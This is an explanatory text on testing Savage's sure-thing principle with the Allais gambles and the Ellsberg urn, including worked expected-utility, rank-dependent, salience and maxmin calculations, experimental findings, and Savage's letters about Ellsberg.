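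### Writing a question that meets the condition

The safest event is the hidden result of a random device that has already run, such as a coin tossed that morning with the result sealed in an envelope. The question should say that the choice can't change the result. It should also say that nobody used a forecast of the subject's answer to set up the event, because an event settled in advance can still depend on such a forecast, as in Newcomb's problem. With a fair coin, the probability of heads is ½ given either act and under do(f) and do(g), so evidential and causal decision theorists agree that the principle applies.

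The event must also be the same under both options. "Your ticket wins" and "the patient you pick is mildly ill" fail because they refer to different tickets or patients depending on the choice. As a check, a bystander who doesn't know what the subject chose should be able to find out whether the event happened. If the event is membership of a group, the question should use the groups as they stood before the choice.

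Realistic stories need more care than coin flips because the subject may think the choice affects the event. If the question is about launching a product and the event is "a competitor enters the market", a sensible subject will assume that the competitor reacts to the launch. The same goes for events that depend on a negotiating partner, a share price or a local vote. Even if the question says that the choice has no influence, the subject may not believe it, and expected utility depends on what the subject believes. After the choices, the tester can ask how likely the event would be if the subject took f, and how likely if the subject took g. If the two answers differ, the tester should check whether the difference could explain the choices before counting them as a violation.

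Depending on the payoffs, an option that is better in each case can remain better overall even if the choice influences the event. In Jeffrey's election, there is little room for such influence. The businessman should refuse to buy if his purchase adds more than 0.09 to the Democrat's chance, because the election matters to him much more than the property. Suppose instead that the payoff from buying is 10 if the Democrat wins and 20 if the Republican wins, while the payoffs from not buying are 0 and 10. Buying is still better by 10 in each case, but each 0.1 it adds to the Democrat's chance lowers its expected payoff by only 1. The two options would be equal only if buying turned a certain Republican victory into a certain Democratic one.

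## Testing with known probabilities: the Allais gambles

The best-known test of the sure-thing principle uses gambles with stated probabilities, so the subject's choice can't influence the event. Allais presented it at a meeting on the theory of risk in Paris in 1952 and published it the next year, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Savage restated it in dollars.

### A hundred tickets

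Savage's version has two choices:

- Gamble I pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble II pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01.
- Gamble III pays $500,000 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble IV pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose I and IV. They would rather have half a million dollars than take even a small risk of getting nothing. But when they will probably get nothing anyway, a 10% chance of winning looks much like an 11% chance, so they choose the bigger prize. Savage first made these choices too, but later changed his mind about one of them. In a passage reprinted as *Allais's paradox* (2016), he conceded that introspection about such gambles seems to count against the sure-thing principle as a norm.

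It is hard to see the conflict from the probabilities alone. It becomes much easier if 100 numbered tickets decide the prizes, a layout that Pawitan and Lee also use:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| IV | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Gambles I and II pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do III and IV. The common consequence on these 89 tickets is $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. On the other 11 tickets, the two choices are identical. By P2, someone who prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV.

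Expected utility gives the same result. If a person prefers I to II, then:

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

Subtract 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides:

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

Add 0.89 × u($0) to both sides:

0.11 × u($500,000) + 0.89 × u($0) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.90 × u($0)

The left side is now the expected utility of III, and the right side is the expected utility of IV. So the person must prefer III to IV, and no choice of utilities is consistent with preferring both I and IV.

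The utilities already allow for ordinary caution about money, so caution does not explain the pattern. Set u($0) = 0 and u($500,000) = 1. A cautious person who values $2,500,000 at only 1.05 should choose I and III, while a bolder one who values it at 1.2 should choose II and IV. Both choices switch at 1.1. Choosing I with IV is known as the Allais pattern. The reverse, choosing II with III, violates the principle equally.

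The table assumes that one draw settles all four gambles. Many experimenters state only the probabilities, so a subject may imagine a separate draw for each gamble. Someone who then chooses I and IV breaks the independence axiom, but breaks P2 only if we also assume that they care about the probabilities and not about which prizes go together. Some theories of the Allais pattern depend on whether people care which prizes go together.

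### Scaling down the chances

Allais posed a second problem, now called the common-ratio problem. He offered a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a 98% chance of 500 million. He then divided both chances by 100, which gave a choice between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million.

Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman used friendlier numbers in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Their respondents chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The common ratio is ¼. Anyone who prefers the certain 3,000 has:

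u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000) + 0.20 × u(0)

Multiply both sides by 0.25:

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000) + 0.05 × u(0)

Add 0.75 × u(0) to both sides:

0.25 × u(3,000) + 0.75 × u(0) > 0.20 × u(4,000) + 0.80 × u(0)

So they must also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. This follows from the independence axiom with α = ¼ and a shared lottery N that always pays nothing.

Economists often draw both problems in a triangle, with the probability of the worst prize along the bottom and the probability of the best prize up the side. Each lottery is a point. For an expected-utility maximiser, lotteries of equal value lie on parallel straight lines. The line from I to II has the same slope as the line from III to IV, so this person must choose either I and III or II and IV. The Allais pattern requires lines of equal value that are steep near the certain prize and flatter near the corner where the person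 almost certainly gets nothing. These lines spread out like a fan, so papers on the subject call the Allais pattern "fanning out" and the reverse pattern "fanning in".

### What people choose

Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem had smaller prizes than Savage's. In one choice, respondents could take 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, they chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Nobody received any of the money, but the amounts were substantial, since the median Israeli family took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

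Of 72 respondents, 82% took the certain 2,400 in the first choice and 83% took the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61% did both, but these figures can't all be exact, because the first two imply that at least 65% did both. In the common-ratio problem, 80% of 95 respondents took the certain 3,000, but 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000.

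Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They used hypothetical amounts scaled to local incomes. Both of Allais's effects appeared in every country, though most effects across the survey were smaller than in 1979. Only 51% now chose the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000, but the common-ratio effect remained because a much larger share chose the 3,000 when it was certain.

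This is strong evidence that the 1979 answers were not peculiar to a few students. But Ruggeri and colleagues deliberately kept the original probabilities and ratios between prizes, so we can't tell from their study how much the effects depend on those numbers.

### How the design changes the answers

They depend on them a great deal. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, gathered the data from past common-consequence experiments and tested, for each one, whether one kind of violation outnumbered the other. They then did the same for the common-ratio problem, and Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reported both sets of results:

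| Result | Common consequence (81 designs) | Common ratio (143 designs) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effect | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| Neither violation clearly more common | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Reverse effect | 19.8% | 10.5% |

The shares depend on which gambles experimenters chose to test. Blavatskyy and his co-authors acknowledge that the usual effect might have been rarer if experimenters had favoured other prizes and probabilities. The comparisons between designs are more useful to a tester.

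Two sets of experiments show particularly well how stakes and wording influence choices. John Conlisk (1989) gave American subjects a version of Allais's problem with a hypothetical top prize of $5 million. He also tried a version that broke the gambles into three steps, and ran a small pilot with real money. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) varied the stakes with a representative sample of the Dutch population and with students in a laboratory. Blavatskyy and colleagues converted the prizes in the table to 2010 dollars.

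| Experiment | Top prize | Subjects | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, usual wording, hypothetical | $8.8 million | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, three steps, hypothetical | $8.8 million | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, pilot, real | $44 | 49 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, hypothetical | $5.7 million | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, hypothetical | $28 | 501 | 15.4% | 5.8% |
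| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, real | $28 | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students, hypothetical | $28 | 79 | 5.1% | 0% |
| Huck and Müller, students, real | $28 | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

Huck and Müller's results suggest that the size of the prize matters more than whether it is actually paid. With a top prize of $28, people gave nearly the same answers for real and hypothetical money, while hypothetical millions roughly doubled how often the public showed the Allais pattern. Most other experiments can't separate the effect of prize size from that of hypothetical payment, because the ones with huge prizes are hypothetical. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that hypothetical payment raises the chance of the Allais pattern by about 10 percentage points, but the estimate becomes statistically uncertain once they allow for similarities among experiments in the same article.

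Conlisk's three-step version shows how much wording can affect choices. Experimenters call a gamble with several stages a compound lottery. A simple compound version of Savage's problem would start with a draw to see whether the ticket is one of the 89 shared ones. If it isn't, the subject gets either $500,000 or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. This makes it easier to see that both of Savage's choices contain the same decision. When Paul Carlin (1990) described chances as frequencies, the Allais pattern also became less common, falling from 41.5% of 65 subjects to 14.1% of 142, with the same hypothetical millions at stake. Across all the common-consequence experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that stating plain probabilities, instead of frequencies or stages, makes the Allais pattern 13.5 percentage points more common.

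The same thing happens in the common-ratio problem. Kahneman and Tversky described a game that ended with nothing 75% of the time and otherwise offered a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Respondents had to choose before the game began, so their overall chances were 25% for the 3,000 and 20% for the 4,000, as in the plain version. This time, most chose the 3,000 option. Ruggeri and colleagues found the same difference between the two wordings in all 19 countries.

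Changing the numbers in the gambles can even reverse the effect. In going from gamble I to gamble II, a person gives up $500,000 on 11 tickets, gains a bigger prize on ten of them and gets nothing on one. Pavlo Blavatskyy (2013) made the chances of the bigger prize and of nothing equal. His subjects chose between a middle prize for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of nothing. They also chose between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the top prize. They played for real money, with a top prize worth about $34. Only 4.3% of the 70 subjects gave the Allais pattern, while 44.3% gave the reverse. A likely reason is that people can easily treat 10% and 11% as the same, but not 25% and 50%.

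People also give the Allais pattern more often when the middle prize is closer to the top one. The frequency rises by about 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the ratio of the middle prize to the top prize. In the common-ratio problem, the common ratio has the strongest influence, and each 0.1 reduction in it raises the frequency of the usual pattern by about 5 percentage points.

An experiment that finds no Allais effect may still contain many violations. In one of Michael Birnbaum's experiments from 2007, 29.4% of 197 subjects gave the Allais pattern and 23.9% gave the reverse. Because the two patterns nearly balanced, the experiment counts as showing no paradox, although more than half of the subjects violated the independence axiom. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* distinguishes an effect, which is a difference in how often a group picks an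 option, from a choice pattern, which belongs to one person. To learn whether a particular subject obeys the principle, a tester needs to look at that subject's choice patterns.

### Certainty and probability weights

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation began with the idea that people give too much weight to outcomes they are sure of, compared with outcomes that are merely likely.

Pawitan and Lee show how much depends on ticket 1 by changing gamble I so that this ticket pays nothing. Gamble II is then at least as good on every ticket and better on ten, so everyone should prefer it. If we put the $500,000 back on ticket 1, most people switch to gamble I. When we make the same change to gamble III, most people still prefer gamble IV. The difference is that the change makes a win certain in gamble I but not in gamble III. Pawitan and Lee see a conflict with another of Savage's postulates, under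 which a change on a small enough event never reverses a strict preference. But the postulate does not specify how small the event must be, and one chance in 100 may be too large, so the answers are compatible with it.

People may dislike the idea of getting nothing rather than be attracted to certainty. Savage's gambles can't distinguish the two explanations, because gamble II is both the only uncertain gamble in its pair and the only one that can pay nothing. A tester could separate the explanations by replacing every zero payoff with a small prize.

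Rank-dependent utility, a theory that the economist John Quiggin developed in the early 1980s, makes the idea of extra weight precise. It uses a weighting function w, which turns probabilities into weights, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. We rank the prizes from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of a gamble is then:

V = Σ πⱼ × u(xⱼ), summed over all prizes

πⱼ = w(p₁ + … + pⱼ) − w(p₁ + … + pⱼ₋₁)

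For the best prize, the weight is w(p₁). For any other prize, it is the weight on getting that prize or better, minus the weight on getting something better. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) built this weighting into a new version of prospect theory, which is the same as rank-dependent utility for gambles without losses.

Researchers usually assume that w is above p for small probabilities and below p for large ones. A crude function with this property is w(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p for every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Let u($0) = 0, u($500,000) = 1 and u($2,500,000) = 1.2. The function gives w(0.10) = 0.14, w(0.11) = 0.149 and w(0.99) = 0.941, so:

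V(I) = 1

V(II) = 0.14 × 1.2 + (0.941 − 0.14) × 1 = 0.969

V(III) = 0.149 × 1 = 0.149

V(IV) = 0.14 × 1.2 = 0.168

This person chooses I and IV. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose II and IV, since 1.01 is more than 1 and 0.12 is more than 0.11.

The violation comes from ticket 1. The bigger prize on tickets 2 to 11 adds 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028 to the gamble's value in both choices. Losing the prize on ticket 1 lowers the value by 1 − 0.941 = 0.059 if the person would otherwise win for certain, but only by 0.149 − 0.14 = 0.009 if they would otherwise win on 11 tickets. The ticket's weight depends on how its prize ranks among the others, and changing the 89 shared tickets changes that ranking. P2 still holds in this theory as long as the ranking stays the same.

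The same function also yields the common-ratio pattern. If u(3,000) = 1 and u(4,000) = 1.28, the certain 3,000 is worth 1, more than the 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 0.77 × 1.28 = 0.986. Dividing both probabilities by four reverses the order. The 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.275, less than the 20% chance of 4,000, which is worth 0.23 × 1.28 = 0.294.

Blavatskyy's even split is a problem for this explanation. With the function above, the loss of the middle prize has a weight of 1 − w(0.75) = 0.275 when the alternative is certain and w(0.50) − w(0.25) = 0.225 when it isn't. The first weight is still larger, so the function can produce the Allais pattern but never the reverse, which was ten times as common among his subjects.

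### When the same draw settles both gambles

Rank-dependent utility values each gamble separately, whereas in another family of theories people compare the gambles outcome by outcome. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory (1982) assumes that people anticipate how they would feel if the option they turned down paid more. In salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo and colleagues proposed in 2012, people pay most attention to the outcomes where the two payoffs contrast most sharply.

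For these theories, it matters whether one draw settles both gambles. If it does, both gambles pay the same on the shared tickets, so the person has nothing to regret there. The common consequence then doesn't affect the choice, and the person obeys P2. If each gamble has its own draw, one may win while the other loses, which changes the outcomes the person compares.

Salience theory can be worked through with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes. The theory multiplies the probability of the most salient outcome by a number δ between 0 and 1, the next by δ², and so on. Let δ = 0.6, and suppose the person values money in proportion to its amount. With one draw, there is a 1% chance that the safer gamble pays 2,400 and the riskier one pays nothing, which is the sharpest contrast. There is a 33% chance that the riskier gamble pays 100 more. The weighted advantages are:

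Safer gamble: 0.6 × 0.01 × 2,400 = 14.4

Riskier gamble: 0.36 × 0.33 × 100 = 11.9

The person takes the safer gamble whatever the other 66% pays, so there is no Allais pattern. Now suppose that the 66% pays nothing and each gamble has its own draw. The sharpest contrast becomes the one in which the riskier gamble pays 2,500 and the safer one pays nothing, with a probability of 0.33 × 0.66. The next is the one in which only the safer gamble pays, with a probability of 0.67 × 0.34. Both may also pay, with a probability of 0.33 × 0.34:

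Riskier gamble: 0.6 × 0.33 × 0.66 × 2,500 + 0.216 × 0.33 × 0.34 × 100 = 329

Safer gamble: 0.36 × 0.67 × 0.34 × 2,400 = 197

The person now takes the riskier gamble. In the other choice, the safer option is a certain 2,400, so separate draws don't affect that choice and the person still takes the 2,400. These two choices form the Allais pattern.

The theories therefore make different predictions about when the Allais pattern can occur:

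| Theory | Separate draws | One draw for both gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | No |
| Rank-dependent utility | Yes | Yes |
| Salience or regret | Yes | No |

Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, tested these predictions on 283 people in Lausanne, most of them students. Each person faced the same gambles with separate draws and with a single draw, in both common-consequence and common-ratio problems. The payments were real and averaged about 58 Swiss francs. The Allais pattern appeared in 28.3% of the possible cases with separate draws and in 16.9% with a single draw. The reverse pattern was much rarer and equally common in both conditions. After subtracting it as a measure of random error, Bruhin and colleagues found the Allais pattern more than twice as frequent with separate draws as with a single draw.

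Neither family of theories can explain both figures. Salience theory predicts no Allais patterns with one draw, and rank-dependent utility predicts no difference between the conditions. Bruhin and colleagues concluded that people differ, and classed 38% of their subjects as mainly weighting probabilities, 34% as mainly following salience and 28% as maximising expected utility. Their model had to sort everyone into one of these three types, but answers to separate questions supported the classification. The salience group was about 1.5 times as likely as the others to choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other, as salience theory predicts.

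The experiment also separated the effect of the draw from the effect of how the gambles looked on the screen. With separate draws, half the subjects saw the gambles side by side, and the other half saw a table of every combination of payoffs. With one draw, everybody saw a table. For subjects who saw tables throughout, the Allais pattern was about 1.6 times as frequent with separate draws as with one draw, after subtracting errors. For the others, whose display changed along with the draw, it was about 2.8 times as frequent. So the link between the payoffs matters by itself, and the display probably adds to the effect.

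In one of the common-consequence problems, neither choice included a certain option. Bruhin and colleagues still found the same difference between separate draws and one draw, so certainty can't be the whole explanation.

### Choosing a version

The ticket table with a single draw is the best display for testing P2 itself. A subject who chooses I and IV from the table can't be responding to separate draws, and could easily have noticed the shared column. People give the Allais pattern less often in this format, but when they do, their choices are more clearly violations of P2. Stating plain probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky did, is better for testing whether a subject chooses as people usually do. Using both formats would show whether the subject's violations depend on the display.

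Large prizes make the Allais pattern more likely, but almost nobody can afford to pay them, and people who have never been offered $2,500,000 may not know what they would do. Small real prizes avoid this problem and give subjects a reason to think. Huck and Müller found little difference between real and hypothetical payment for small prizes, so not paying subjects may matter less than economists tend to assume.

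If a tester pays for one choice picked at random, the whole session becomes a compound lottery, and a subject who violates the independence axiom may not treat each question as if it stood alone. Bruhin and colleagues had each subject draw a sealed envelope before starting. It contained the one choice from that part of the session that would determine the payment, so the draw was over before the subject began to answer.

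The ratio between the prizes matters as much as their size. If a subject values $2,500,000 at three times as much as $500,000, gambles II and IV are far better than the alternatives, and even a fairly strong attraction to certainty won't change its choices. The test is most sensitive near the point of indifference, where the subject values the top prize at 1.1 times as much as the middle one. The tester can't observe this ratio directly, but can repeat the problem with several top prizes, from just above $500,000 upwards, and see where the subject switches in each choice. A subject that maximizes expected utility switches from I to II at the same top prize as from III to IV. An even split like Blavatskyy's is also worth including, since the usual numbers tend to reveal only one kind of violation.

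The common-consequence problem is the more direct test of P2, because its two choices differ only in what the shared tickets pay. The common-ratio problem tests the independence axiom, and it tests P2 only with the extra steps that connect the two. It has simpler numbers and only two prizes, and past experiments found the usual effect in it more often. However, the options in its scaled-down choice are so close in value that people may make more mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, found both effects even after using repeated choices and response times to separate preferences from errors. Some economists ask subjects to put a price on each gamble instead of choosing between them, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) compare the two methods in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired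 Valuations*.

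## Testing with unknown probabilities: the Ellsberg urn

Allais's gambles come with stated probabilities, but most decisions do not. Savage's businessman was never told the chance of a Republican victory, yet Savage's theory requires him to choose as if he had some probability in mind. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described choices in which many thoughtful people don't choose this way.

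### One urn, two choices

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are yellow or blue in a proportion that the subject does not know. (Ellsberg used other colours. These come from Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*.) The tester will draw one ball at random, and the subject chooses between the first two bets and then between the last two:

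| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Yellow (0 to 60) | Blue (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Yellow | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or blue | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Yellow or blue | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg questioned colleagues informally and found that people very often chose "red" and then "yellow or blue". A smaller number chose "yellow" and then "red or blue". Both patterns violate P2. As in the horse race, only the common consequence changes, here from $0 to $100 on blue, so under P2 someone who prefers "red" to "yellow" must also prefer "red or blue" to "yellow or blue".

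The usual answers also rule out any single probability for yellow. There are only two prizes, so an expected-utility maximiser simply takes the bet that is more likely to win, however cautious they are about money. Let y be the probability of yellow and b the probability of blue. Then:

"Red" over "yellow" requires 1/3 > y.

"Yellow or blue" over "red or blue" requires y + b > 1/3 + b, so y > 1/3.

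No number meets both conditions, so the choices conflict with an assumption more basic than expected utility. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) write in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that such choices violate the hypothesis that probabilities can represent a person's uncertain beliefs.

### Judging a bet by its worst probability

In both choices, most people take the bet with a known chance of winning. The chance is 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "yellow or blue". The chance for "yellow" could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and for "red or blue" anything from 1/3 to 1. Ellsberg called this lack of reliable information about probabilities "ambiguity". People who prefer known chances to comparable unknown ones are averse to ambiguity.

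Another of Ellsberg's examples isolates the preference for known probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins. If these choices revealed the probabilities people assign, red and black in the second urn would each have a probability below one half, even though the two must add up to one.

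A simple fear of the worst result can't explain this, because every bet can pay either $0 or $100. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, instead considered the worst expected utility. Their chooser has a set C of admissible probability distributions and gives each act f the value:

V(f) = the minimum, over every p in C, of Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

The chooser then takes the act with the highest value, which explains the name "maxmin". If C contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. Suppose that u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and that the chooser admits every possible number of yellow balls:

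| Bet | No yellow balls | 30 yellow balls | 60 yellow balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or blue | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow or blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The chooser takes "red", since 1/3 is more than 0, and "yellow or blue", since 2/3 is more than 1/3. P2 fails because adding the blue prize to "yellow" removes the ambiguity, while adding it to "red" creates some.

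The chooser can give the usual answers without taking the extreme cases seriously, as long as C includes one urn with fewer than 30 yellow balls and another with more than 30. But if the chooser is sure that there are between 10 and 25 yellow balls, the worst case for "red or blue" is 65/90, which beats 60/90 for "yellow or blue". The chooser then takes "red" and "red or blue" and obeys P2, so a tester can't conclude from those answers that a subject is indifferent to ambiguity.

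Ellsberg had already proposed a milder rule, which takes a weighted average of the expected utility under the chooser's best estimate and the worst expected utility. The estimate gets weight ρ, which measures the chooser's confidence in it, and the worst case gets 1 − ρ. If the estimate is 30 yellow balls and ρ is 1/4, "yellow" is worth 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/12, and "red or blue" is worth 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 5/12. The choices are the same as before. On this urn, Ellsberg's rule is equivalent to maxmin with a narrower range, here from 7.5 to 52.5 yellow balls. The less common pattern fits a chooser who looks at each bet's best case, which makes "yellow" worth 2/3 and "red or blue" worth 1.

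### What the Allais gambles miss

A maxmin chooser can pass every Allais test. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom to certainty-independence, which applies only when the shared part of the two mixtures is the same in every state. A lottery with stated probabilities meets this condition because its chances don't depend on the contents of any urn. The full independence axiom still holds among such lotteries, so the chooser never shows the Allais pattern, whatever the prizes.

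Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the axiom to allow for hedging. In the worst case, betting on yellow and betting on blue are both worth 0. If a coin toss decides between them, the chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the urn contains. A maxmin chooser is therefore indifferent between the two bets but prefers the coin toss to either. The full axiom would require indifference among all three. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced that requirement with an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either.

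A chooser can also fail the Allais test but pass the urn test. This can happen if they follow rank-dependent utility, the theory that turns probabilities into weights, and have a definite probability for yellow. They will pass the urn test because it has only two prizes, so the bet more likely to win always gets the larger weight. A tester therefore needs both tests, whether the subject is a person or a language model.

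### Setting up the urn

Many subjects will think yellow and blue equally likely. An expected-utility maximiser with that belief is indifferent in both choices, and if it picks at random it will give the usual answers a quarter of the time. The tester can prevent this by using 29 red balls in the first question and 31 in the second, with the other 60 unchanged. "Red" is then sensible only if the subject expects at most 29 yellow balls, and "yellow or blue" only if the subject expects at least 31. Ellsberg reported that many people still preferred "red" to "yellow" after he removed one red ball.

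Removing more red balls measures how strong the aversion is. Under Ellsberg's rule, a subject who estimates that there are 30 yellow balls switches to betting on yellow when the number of red balls drops below 30ρ. This threshold is 22.5 if ρ is 3/4 and 7.5 if ρ is 1/4. A maxmin chooser who considers every possible mix of balls would still prefer to bet on red when only one red ball is left, which is very hard to defend.

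The subject may also suspect, as Ellsberg imagined, that the experimenter has rigged the urn. If the subject thinks the tester will fill it after hearing the choice, then the number of yellow balls depends on the act, so Pearl's condition fails and avoiding "yellow" is sensible. The tester should fill and seal the urn before the subject chooses, and tell the subject so. Letting the subject pick the winning colour would also help, but a subject can then remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to pick.

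The tester also should not pay for both choices from the same draw. "Red" and "yellow or blue" together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do "yellow" and "red or blue". An ambiguity-averse subject who noticed this could choose either pair.

### Savage's response

Ellsberg tried his questions on several leading theorists. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the axioms, or said that they would. Others violated them, thought about the conflict and kept their answers. Savage did this when Ellsberg tested him in February 1958. He had treated his own answer to Allais as an error and corrected it, but he never published a proper reply to Ellsberg. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia (2021) traced Savage's reaction through his letters.

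In March 1962 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the subjective theory of probability, asked Savage whether he had seen Ellsberg's claim that Savage was inconsistent. Savage replied that he had read the paper and discussed it thoroughly with Ellsberg, and he did not deny having given the answers. He thought Ellsberg was blind to some aspects of the subject, but that there might be "a grain of truth" in what he was trying to say.

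Savage was cooler that May in a letter to the economist William Fellner, who had published a similar criticism alongside Ellsberg's. He felt that Ellsberg's ideas did not advance a theory of how people ought to choose. A year later he conceded to Fellner that his own assumptions were unsatisfactory in some ways, but said he didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. When Fellner singled out the sure-thing principle as arbitrary, Savage answered that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system".

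Zappia concludes that Savage held back out of methodological caution and did not reject the substance of the criticism. The letters support this fairly well, though Savage's failure to deny his own violation is weak evidence, as Zappia acknowledges. Savage was also trying to persuade statisticians to start every analysis from a precise probability, so he had a reason to keep his doubts private. He admitted to de Finetti that he could not give anything like a precise probability for total war in the near future. He died in 1971, 15 years before Gilboa and Schmeidler circulated their axioms.

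### Learning about the urn

If people violate P2 because they lack information, then watching draws from the urn should reduce the violations. Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, tested this on 63 students in Johannesburg. Their urn held 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue balls, but the students knew only the total. Each student answered 15 pairs of questions, with prizes that varied from pair to pair:

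| Bet | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Middle prize | Nothing | Top prize |
| B | Middle prize | Middle prize | Middle prize |
| A′ | Nothing | Nothing | Top prize |
| B′ | Nothing | Middle prize | Middle prize |

Only the red column differs between the upper and lower pairs, so P2 allows choosing A with A′ or B with B′. After every question, 31 of the students drew a ball and saw its colour. The other 32 saw no draws.

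The students who saw draws learned from them. At the end, they estimated the share of blue balls at 54% on average, compared with 36% in the other group. But their rate of violations showed no trend, while the rate in the group that saw no draws fell by about one percentage point with each pair of questions. Nicholls and colleagues had expected the opposite and could not explain the result.

The experiment is weak evidence that information doesn't help. The groups were small, the one that saw draws violated P2 more often from the start, and the difference between their trends was not statistically significant. Students in the group that saw draws also saw a ball between the two questions of a pair, so an expected-utility maximiser could have changed their mind. The design also doesn't isolate ambiguity. Once a student knows the probabilities, choosing B and then A′ is the Allais pattern,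 so learning could have removed the ambiguity and left other violations in place. Most of the violations were A with B′, which Nicholls and colleagues associate with optimism about unknown chances, whereas Ellsberg's subjects were mostly cautious.

Counting violations may also be too crude to detect a change in ρ. Under Ellsberg's rule, raising ρ from 1/4 to 3/4 triples the value of "yellow" on his urn, from 1/12 to 1/4, but this is still less than the 1/3 for "red", so the answers don't change. The price a subject would pay for each bet would show the change. Ellsberg found that people paid more for a draw from his unknown two-colour urn after seeing a small balanced sample, though still much less than for a draw from the known one.

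### Caution or mistake

Ellsberg defended ambiguity aversion as a sensible policy for someone who knows their best guess is unreliable. When the stakes are high, such a person favours options whose expected value doesn't depend much on the guess, as long as this means giving up little expected value. In the urn problem, a chooser whose best guess is 30 yellow balls gives up nothing by betting on red, since by that estimate red and yellow are equally likely to win. Ellsberg added that the policy is predictable, produces no circular preferences and never selects an act that is worse than another in every state.

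De Finetti and Savage nearly granted part of this in a joint 1962 paper. A committee whose members hold different probabilities has no obvious single probability. They compared such a committee to one person who has consulted several respected experts and heard different answers.

Critics reply that the best estimate already allows for the possibility that the urn contains few yellow balls, so giving that possibility extra weight counts it twice. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa developed this objection into an argument using a coin toss. One option is a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on yellow or blue if it lands tails. The other is a bet on yellow on heads and on red or blue on tails. Someone with the usual preferences prefers the first option whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by the sure-thing principle they should prefer it overall. But whatever ball is drawn, each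 option wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both have a 50% chance of winning and there is no reason to prefer either.

Raiffa reported that people who were inclined to violate the axioms obeyed them once he suggested a different way of looking at the problem. Fellner, however, found that many very intelligent people kept their preference after hearing both sides. A maxmin chooser can answer that the coin removes the ambiguity, so a preference between the separate bets need not carry over to the mixtures. This answer is consistent, but it gives up the case-by-case reasoning that made Savage's principle attractive.

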